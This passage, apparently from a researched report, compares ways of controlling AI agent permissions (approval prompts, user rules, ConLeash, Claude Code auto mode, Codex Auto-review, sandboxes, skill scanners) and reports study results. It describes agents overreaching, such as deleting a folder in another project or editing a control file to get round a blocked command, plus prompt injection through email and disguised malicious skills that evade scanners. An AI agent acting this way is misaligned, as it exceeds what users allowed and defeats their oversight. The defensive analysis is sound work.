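People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between the actions, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Completion rates for the required actions stayed high in all three groups, so the other two hadn't blocked more overreach simply by refusing everything.

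The rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40%, but the time saved was too small to be reliable. Participants spent about 98 seconds on prompts and 31 seconds writing the rules. Since they would write the rules only once, they might save about 45 seconds on each similar day afterwards, compared with approving every action.

The group with model review is a useful test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful. These participants saw the same seven cases of overreach as those asked to approve every action, but eight fewer routine prompts. They also knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They took about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with eight for those asked about every action, but still approved slightly more of the overreach. However, nobody saw more than 18 prompts, so participants had little time to develop the fatigue that fewer prompts are meant to prevent.

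### Why people's own rules blocked less

Participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Each of these 16 made four decisions about rules and then 13 about actions, only one fewer than if they had approved every action.

Under such rules, the share of overreach that gets blocked is

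n + a × r

where *n* is the share covered by "never", *a* is the share covered by "ask", and *r* is how often people refuse when asked. The group faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" blocked 31, "do it automatically" let 15 run, and "ask" led to 199 prompts, of which participants refused 66. This gives

0.127 + 0.812 × 0.332 ≈ 0.396

If the people using rules had refused prompts as often as the people asked to approve each action, they would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than that group did. The rules themselves therefore caused little of the loss, most of which came from how people answered the prompts the rules produced.

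The prompts in this group may have reached more permissive people. Someone who would have refused to let the assistant read her bank transactions could have written "never", so her refusal wouldn't count as an answer to a prompt. But that can't explain the whole gap, because 60.4% of all 245 cases, with or without a prompt, went ahead, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action.

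Yan can't say why these participants approved more. Perhaps people who have just told the assistant to ask see a prompt less as a warning than as a sign that it is following their rule. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three schemes, including the one that blocked the least.

Many participants also had firmer views before the day began than their rules or answers to prompts suggest. In 56 cases of overreach, a participant had answered "never" to a matching example beforehand but then chosen "ask" as the rule. When the prompt appeared, participants approved 24 of the 56.

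For three of the categories, "ask" was a reasonable choice. "Never spend money" would have stopped the airport ride, and "do it automatically" would have bought the lounge pass. But both attempts to read private information that day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without getting in the way of any task. Even so, 23 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach, about as much as the group with model review. Participants couldn't know in advance, though, that no task would need private information, which is the basic difficulty with writing rules early.

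### Would the result hold in daily use?

Yan's study assigned people to schemes at random at first, but put all later recruits in the group that wrote rules. This could have skewed the result, but it doesn't explain the gap, which was even larger among the 94 people assigned at random. Among them, those who wrote rules blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved every action. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the estimate is imprecise.

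The extra approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the user might welcome it. Nearly everybody approved the call to the airport, for example. Without that call, people still approved more of the overreach they saw when they used their own rules (61%) than with model review (40%) or when asked about each action (32%). But judged by what participants had said beforehand that they wanted, the group with rules did only about three points worse than the group with model review, a difference that could easily be chance.

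The short session probably made per-action approval look more effective than it is. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, and participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, with no money or data of their own at stake. Daily work usually brings more prompts and fewer bad ones. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session.

If people became equally careless under both schemes, even the rules from this experiment would protect them better than approving every action. At a refusal rate of 5%, per-action approval would block 5% of overreach, while the rules would block

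0.127 + 0.812 × 0.05 ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Almost all of that comes from the few "never" rules, which work just as well when the user is tired. With the same refusal rate under both schemes, the rules do better whenever people refuse less than about two thirds of the overreach they see. They did worse in the experiment only because the people who wrote rules refused much less often.

The group with model review had a different advantage, because the model referred all seven cases of overreach to participants. If it had missed two of them at random and participants had kept refusing at the same rate, the group would have blocked about 38% of the overreach, no better than the group with rules.

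The rules also had an advantage, because Yan had assigned every action to the right category beforehand. A real host has to work out whether a tool call counts as deleting or publishing. Yan built a program that uses a language model to do this from each tool's name, description and input format. In a simulation, "never" rules that relied on these classifications failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Asking the user whenever the classification was uncertain reduced this to 11% but caused more unnecessary prompts. The simulation used ordinary tools, whereas a publisher who wants to evade a rule can write a misleading description. A rule can also stay in force after the tool it was written for has changed, since many hosts don't detect such changes.

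The experiment compared approval of single actions with standing rules. It did not test how either compares with one decision about the whole tool, because nobody in it installed a tool or decided whether to trust a server.

### Reusing an approval within limits

One way to get fewer prompts without giving blanket permission is to let an approval cover similar calls and ask again when a call goes further. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built such a system, called ConLeash. It sits between the host and the MCP servers, checks each call before it reaches the server, and describes it by four properties:

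- where the data comes from
- where the data goes
- whether the data is sensitive
- what the call does, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program

A new call may run without a prompt if each of these lies within what the user has already approved. In symbols, a call φ falls within an approved boundary φ′ if

source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊆ sensitivity′ and effects ⊆ effects′

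where ⊑ means "no wider than" and ⊆ means "contained in". Suppose the developer lets the agent read files in the folder that holds her test results. It can then read any ordinary file there. If it tries to search her whole home directory, ConLeash asks again because the source is wider. If it tries to delete one of the test files, ConLeash asks because deleting is a new effect.

The prompt for an email offers several lasting approvals, which limit which files the agent may attach and whom it may email. The developer could save the rule "test results to this colleague", which Claude Code's own permission rules can't express for an MCP tool. If the agent later tried to email someone else, the developer would get a new prompt.

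Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as "never send files outside the project folder to external recipients". A language model translates each prohibition into a formal rule that later approvals cannot override. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data across calls, so an archive made from a sensitive file still counts as sensitive.

In one study, 16 people completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts that offered "allow", "deny" or "always allow" for the whole tool. They gave a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run because an earlier approval covered them. The rest led to a prompt or a block, though the tasks were so short that there was little chance to reuse an approval. In three further tasks, participants wrote 48 prohibitions. ConLeash enforced 45 of them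 but couldn't interpret the other three, which included "don't touch my photos".

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. This is encouraging, although one of the researchers moderated every session, which may have biased participants toward the new system. A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues don't report how often participants refused calls that crossed a limit. A lasting approval with limits is safer than one without them only if users sometimes refuse those calls.

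Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. By their own definition of a limit, 291 calls went beyond what the user had already approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, or 95.5%. An "always allow" rule for the tool or the server caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. Auto mode is designed to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves, not those that go beyond earlier approvals. In one session, the agent deleted a folder in a different project from the one it was working on, and auto mode approved this as an ordinary file operation.

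Most of the 291 calls may have been harmless, and the user might have approved them. If ConLeash had prompted the developers for each call it caught, they would have seen about six prompts per session, compared with 29 if every call needed approval. They would have stopped about 57% of the caught calls if they refused as often as the people in Yan's experiment who were asked to approve every action, but only about 32% if they refused as rarely as the people with their own rules.

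Li and colleagues report even better accuracy on a benchmark of 984 constructed sessions, where ConLeash decided 98.2% of calls correctly. But they derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so the result shows that the system applies its limits consistently and provides little evidence about whether users would want those limits. They also assume that servers aren't malicious, so ConLeash doesn't protect against a mail server that secretly copies every message.

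### Predicting what the user would answer

Another way to reduce prompts is to learn from a user's past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people trained an imaginary personal assistant that asked to share their data with tools for tasks such as booking a flight or filing taxes. Participants could answer "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share". A quarter of the questions included data the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

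Participants had also selected the data they thought each task required. The table combines the lasting and one-time answers.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared it | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| No | Yes | 78.4% | 21.5% |
| No | No | 37.6% | 62.5% |

People who recognised that data was unnecessary refused to share it about three times as often as people who didn't. This suggests that explaining the reason for a tool's request could improve decisions, although the difference may also reflect trust, since trusting people may be more likely both to believe a request and to grant it. Even those who recognised unnecessary data shared it in more than a third of cases.

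Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicts a person's answers. A language model receives the person's earlier decisions, some facts about them (such as their age group and attitude to privacy), and suggestions based on people who answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Always sharing would have been right about 69% of the time, because most answers in the test data were approvals. The system wrongly shared data in 15.2% of cases where the person had refused.

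Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only if it was confident, but it could then decide only about a quarter of requests, and the user would have to answer the rest. A new user would get less help, because without any history the system was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than a policy of always sharing. After the user had made decisions on one to four tasks, accuracy was 77.7%.

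These figures cover only the answers "always share" and "never share", which made up about 45% of all answers. The system's accuracy on cases where people wanted to be asked again is unknown. Many people in this study and Yan's experiment avoided a lasting decision. Software practitioners may be more willing to decide in advance, since fewer than a quarter of those in the survey described earlier refused to give blanket permission.

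A system that predicts people's answers also learns their mistakes. If a user tends to share more data than a task needs, a system that predicted their answers perfectly would share too much too. Except when analyzing such oversharing, Wu and colleagues considered only requests for data that the task needed. The test of the predictor seems to have had the same limit. If so, the predictor's accuracy is not evidence that it would block requests for data the task doesn't need.

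### What existing systems combine

An ideal scheme would require little effort from the user, express her permissions precisely and enforce them reliably. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) looked for these qualities in 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. Twelve keep the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them. Eleven express permissions in a formal language, which reduces ambiguity. Twelve enforce permissions deterministically, so the same rule always gives the same result for the same call. Of the 12 low-effort systems, five also enforce permissions deterministically and two use a formal language, but none of the 21 systems has all three qualities.

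ConLeash, which isn't among the 21, comes close. It turns plain-language prohibitions into formal rules and applies them with fixed logic, but a language model has to describe each call first. In tests with several servers, the model sometimes described similar calls differently, and ConLeash then asked again unnecessarily.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four relied on prompts at least some of the time, compared with only three of the 21 proposals. The ordinary ChatGPT chat mode prompted the user for every action that needed a permission and offered no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without a prompt. Codex offered optional review by a model, but users could turn it on only for all tools in a session or for none. Users therefore had to choose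 between frequent prompts and a reviewer they had little control over.

An approval setting may not always produce a prompt. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without an approval prompt, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little damage, but a user who chose this setting to review every action had no way to know that some would happen without her approval.

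Most commercial agents let users edit their permissions later, while only six of the 21 proposals clearly did. This matters for standing rules in particular, because users often discover that a rule is too broad only after it has allowed something they didn't want. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was one exception. A session kept its access to a folder for as long as the session remained in the app's history, and Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that access within the app.

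### Choosing a scheme for each kind of action

The safest scheme depends on the action, and hosts such as Claude Code already let users mix schemes. A "never" rule is best for actions the user can rule out completely, because it doesn't depend on her attention. Per-action approval suits rare actions that are hard to undo, since she needs to see the details and won't see the prompt often enough to stop reading it. A limited permission suits frequent actions that she can easily reverse, because it reduces the number of prompts with little risk.

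For her mail server, the developer could allow `create_draft`, keep the prompt for `send_message`, and refuse `search_mail` if the agent doesn't need to read her mailbox. If one in ten mail calls sends a message, she would answer a tenth as many prompts as she would if she approved every call. None of these studies tested this combination, so recommending it is a judgement based on the evidence for its parts.

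| Scheme | Prompts | What the user knows when she decides | Evidence of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval for each tool | One per tool | The publisher's description, but not how the agent will use the tool | No experiment with agent tools |
| Approval of every action | 18 for 18 actions | The exact action | Blocked 59.6% of overreach in a short session; attention probably falls with repetition |
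| Model review, then prompts | 10 for 18 actions | The exact action, for those the model passes on | Blocked 53.9%, with a model that passed on all the overreach |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 for 18 actions, after writing four rules | Only the category in advance; the exact action if the rule says "ask" | Blocked 39.6%, mainly because people chose "ask" and then approved |
| Approvals with limits (ConLeash) | None for 41.9% of calls | The exact action, and how far each lasting approval would reach | Caught 95.5% of calls beyond earlier approvals; no figure for how many users refused |
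| Predicted answers (Wu and colleagues) | None for about a quarter of requests, if it answers only when confident | Nothing about requests the system answers; the data and the tool for the others | Matched 94.4% of people's answers when confident; no test of whether it stops overreach |

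## What protects users when they approve a harmful tool?

Suppose the developer connected the mail server without checking anything, and it turns out to be harmful. Her approval didn't protect her, so any other protection has to work without her attention. A sandbox can limit what programs reach on her computer and network. An automated reviewer can judge the agent's actions in her place. A scan or test run can catch a harmful tool before it runs on her machine, and her employer can decide which tools she may install.

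### Limits on files and network access

In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that limits the shell commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), commands can read and write files in the agent's working folder but can't change files outside it. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that allows approved addresses and asks the user about new ones. The operating system enforces both limits, including on programs that a command starts, so they hold even if the model misreads the task or follows a stranger's instructions.

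The sandbox has to limit both network access and file changes. With open network access, a harmful command could send out the user's login keys. If the command could change any file, it could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network. The post is less clear about which files the agent can read. In one place it says the agent can access only specific folders, and in another it says only that the sandbox blocks changes elsewhere. A user who wants to keep the agent from reading her passwords would need to check the sandbox's read settings.

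In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. A developer who would otherwise answer 200 prompts a day would answer 32, which should slow habituation. But Anthropic does not report how many harmful commands the sandbox contained.

The sandbox also appears not to cover the mail server. Anthropic's current documentation, *Sandboxing*, describes the sandbox as a feature of the shell tool, and the mail server is a separate program. Anthropic has published the underlying software, which can confine MCP servers too, but the developer would have to set that up, and someone who approves a server without reading is unlikely to do so.

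A confined mail server would still need her mailbox password and a connection to her mail provider. The network limit can't block a copy of her message to a stranger without also blocking the message to her colleague, because both go to the provider's address. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of similar failures along permitted network paths.

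One remedy is to keep the real credential outside the sandbox. Claude Code's web version does this for code repositories. The agent gets a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks what the agent is trying to do, for example whether it is pushing code only to the branch configured for the session, before attaching the real credential. A similar proxy for mail could hold the developer's password and accept messages only to her colleague, but somebody would have to write it and keep the list of recipients up to date.

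### How Claude Code's auto mode judges an action

A sandbox can't tell whether a permitted action is a good idea. Auto mode leaves that judgement to a reviewing model. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, but sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands.
2. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files.
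3. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control.
4. It passes everything else to the reviewing model, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
5. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.
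6. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If nobody is present, it ends the run.

The reviewing model applies more than 20 rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion or sending internal data to outsiders. It then checks for exceptions and whether the user's messages authorised the action. It receives those messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and hostile text in an email can't reach it directly. But the reviewer often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent sends mail to an unfamiliar address, for example, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the address came from the developer's contacts or from a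 stranger's message.

The developer's "don't ask again" rule for `send_message` doesn't let the agent run code, so it would apparently stay in force at the first step. That step comes before the model's review, so her messages would never reach the reviewing model.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic has published error rates from several tests. In the table, a miss is a harmful or unwanted action that auto mode allowed.

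| Actions tested | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | 17% missed |
| Constructed attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Constructed attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not published | 7% missed, down from 12% |

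The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for daily use because it comes from real sessions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The quick first look alone would have missed 6.6% of those cases, but it would also have blocked 85 of every 1,000 ordinary actions. The full process blocks four, so Anthropic accepted more misses to interrupt users less.

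In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The study with paid testers also shows that a human reviewer would add little to auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. If either could have blocked any command, together they would have missed 110 of the 1,053, compared with 116 for auto mode alone.

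The improvement on Apollo's attacks looks real but slightly flattering. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks and strengthened the reviewer against them. On attacks it had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had started with the same 12% miss rate there, it would have ended at

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

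Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so their tasks may also have differed.

### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates, mainly because they concentrated on hard cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests. A typical request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", on a system that also holds similar jobs the user has no right to cancel. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

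| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewing model saw | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored object, it sometimes edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. It wasn't trying to evade the reviewer. Auto mode exempts project files on the assumption that a bad edit is easy to notice and undo, which isn't true if the file controls something outside the project.

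The researchers note that their 81.0% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the user's environment. It does show that a model can be a poor judge of what a vague request permits. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% with no reviewer to only 32.8%.

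*Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented if the instruction to make it came from the user's own input. Auto mode's reviewer is designed to look for the user's consent, so a user who asks for something harmful by mistake may get little protection. One firm exception Anthropic describes is that the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks.

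The reviewer also judges an action by its text, which may not show the harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command meant to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. Each project defines what "clean" means, so the command can delete only the old files in one project and the source code in another. The researchers tested 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that also destroyed a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing reviewed the agent's commands. They ran auto mode with other companies' models, so Anthropic's own models might do better.

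Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what changes. A model compares those changes with the user's task, and Caper either keeps them or restores the earlier state. When it replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, Caper reduced harm to 6.9% and blocked only 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. However, the researchers had partly built the test themselves, and nobody in it tried to fool Caper. Caper also can't try out actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, and it reviews only shell commands, not calls to MCP tools.

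In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his weblog that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but doubted that any version of it could stop an agent from running a malicious package after following a project's instructions to fetch it. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### OpenAI's reviewer in Codex

Codex combines a sandbox with Auto-review, a second agent that approves or refuses requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the main agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, the user would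 have had to answer all 720 requests.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests sampled from OpenAI staff's work. It refused 90.3% of constructed cases of overreach and 99.3% of constructed attacks that planted instructions for the agent. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack. Including others, such as deleting or altering data, lowers it to 90.2%, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the cases Auto-review let through weren't serious.

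These rates can't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because each company used its own tests. Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from another company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex result is more informative about reviewers, because 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without restrictions. Auto-review and the sandbox together stopped about two thirds of those. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

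OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Auto-review*, shows two other differences from auto mode. The reviewer receives tool output, which gives it more context but also exposes it to any hostile text in that output. It checks an MCP call only if the call would otherwise prompt the user, so a server's misleading labels may hide calls from the reviewer as well as the user.

Users can override an Auto-review refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and Auto-review can refuse again. This is a much narrower permission than "don't ask again". OpenAI warns that its own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it doesn't expect such systems to offer guarantees.

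### Checks before installation

Both reviewers judge what the agent does, so they miss a local server that steals files without waiting for a tool call. A check before installation could catch it. Skills need such checks most. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that one marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the format's introduction, most of them unvetted.

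A static scanner reads a skill's files without running them. It looks for suspicious patterns, such as a command that sends a password file to a web address, or asks a language model whether the text looks malicious. The other approach is to run the skill in isolation and watch what it does. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, built a system of this kind called SkillDetonate. An agent follows the skill's instructions inside a sandbox. When it tries to read a password or key, it receives a marker instead of the real secret. SkillDetonate raises an alarm if:

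- a marked secret reaches an internet address that isn't on the approved list
- the skill writes to folders where it has no business
- the skill installs or runs a program from an untrusted source

| | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of real malicious skills in their original form | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| Caught, of synthetic attacks in their original form | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| Time per skill | 153 seconds | 21 seconds |

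Attackers can evade static scanners. When the researchers disguised the real malicious skills, the detection rate of Cisco's scanner fell to about 10%, while SkillDetonate's results hardly changed. Across original and disguised versions, SkillDetonate caught 97% of the synthetic attacks and 87% of the real malicious skills, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless skills.

The 87% detection rate leaves out 81 of the 703 real malicious skills because the researchers couldn't run them in their sandbox. If SkillDetonate missed all 81, its detection rate would be about 77%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since it comes from three false alarms in 150 tests of what appear to be 50 different skills.

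Most misses happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. A different agent, or the same one on another day, might follow it on the user's machine. Other misses involved skills that needed an account or an outside service that the sandbox lacked. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes a similar system, warns that a single run can't cover everything a skill might do, so a run that shows no harmful behavior doesn't prove that the skill is harmless.

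Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, people would still need to check the skills that SkillDetonate flags. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, SkillDetonate would catch about 87 of them and raise about 198 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be real. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would turn away many honest authors. If it instead showed the alarms to users as warnings, users would learn that most of them are false.

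If a marketplace saved time by running only the skills that a static scanner flags, it would let through any harmful skill that fooled the scanner. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes an earlier study that collected 98,380 skills and ran only the 4,287 that static checks had marked as suspicious. That is reasonable for research, but a large marketplace could probably run them all. At 153 seconds each, the 98,380 skills would take about 174 days on one machine, or less than two days on 100 machines.

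The researchers tested only skills, not MCP servers. A local server could go through a similar check, but the result would remain useful only if the user pinned the server's code, and users can't pin a remote server's code.

### Leaving the decision to an employer

A company can take the choice of tools away from individual users. It can keep an allowlist of approved tools and have the host refuse all others. It can also run a private registry of packages that staff have checked, and block installation from public registries. Because the private registry holds fixed versions, a new release reaches employees only after somebody has looked at it. The company can also distribute settings that users can't change.

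Companies can manage settings centrally in both Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code administrators can make auto mode the default or turn it off, and can add rules that block an action even if a user requests it. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and, according to Anthropic, no longer depends on a hand-maintained list of permitted commands. In Codex, a company's policy for Auto-review overrides a user's own.

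Trained reviewers will probably do better than users. If 500 employees each spent five minutes checking the same mail server, they would spend almost 42 hours in total. One reviewer could use about the same time, a full working week, to run the server in isolation and read its code. She also doesn't need the tool for her own work, so she can refuse it more easily.

How much better specialists do is unknown. The studies of Claude Code's prompts, the browser game and users' own rules all tested people answering prompts themselves, not specialists vetting tools for others. Technical skill alone may not be enough, judging by Linux users' record with phishing warnings. Specialists who approve dozens of harmless tools a week could also become habituated.

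A central decision also means that one mistake can expose everyone who wants the tool. Suppose 500 employees want a harmful server, and each has an 80% chance of approving it. On average, 400 of them install it. If a central reviewer decides instead and has a 40% chance of approving it, the average falls to 200, but the actual number is either 0 or 500. An employer that uses an allowlist therefore still needs to sandbox the tools on it. It also needs to answer requests quickly, because people who wait weeks for a tool may look for a way around the list.

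### The mail server, approved without reading

The developer's mail server could steal files from her computer or secretly copy every message to an outsider. Even if the server isn't malicious, a sentence in somebody's email could mislead the agent into using it to send customer records to a stranger. The table shows whether each safeguard would prevent these harms, assuming the server is local.

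| Safeguard | Server steals her files | Server copies every message | Agent emails customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the server | Yes, if it blocks access to the files or to unknown addresses | Only if the copies go directly to an unknown address, not through her mail provider | No |
| Auto mode | No, because the server can act without a tool call | No, because the reviewing model sees only what the agent gives the server | Perhaps, but her "don't ask again" rule would apparently let the message pass without review |
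| Test run before installation | Probably, if the theft happens during the test | Only if the test includes a working mailbox | No |
| Employer's allowlist | Only if the reviewer notices | Only if the reviewer notices | Only if the employer also restricts sending |

A remote server couldn't take the user's files by itself, but it could copy her messages on the publisher's machines, where neither her sandbox nor a test run could stop it.

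Her best protection against message copying is to limit what the server receives. She could give it a new mail account with none of her other mail in it, and use the server only in sessions where the agent can't read customer records. A server that copied every message would then collect little more than test results.
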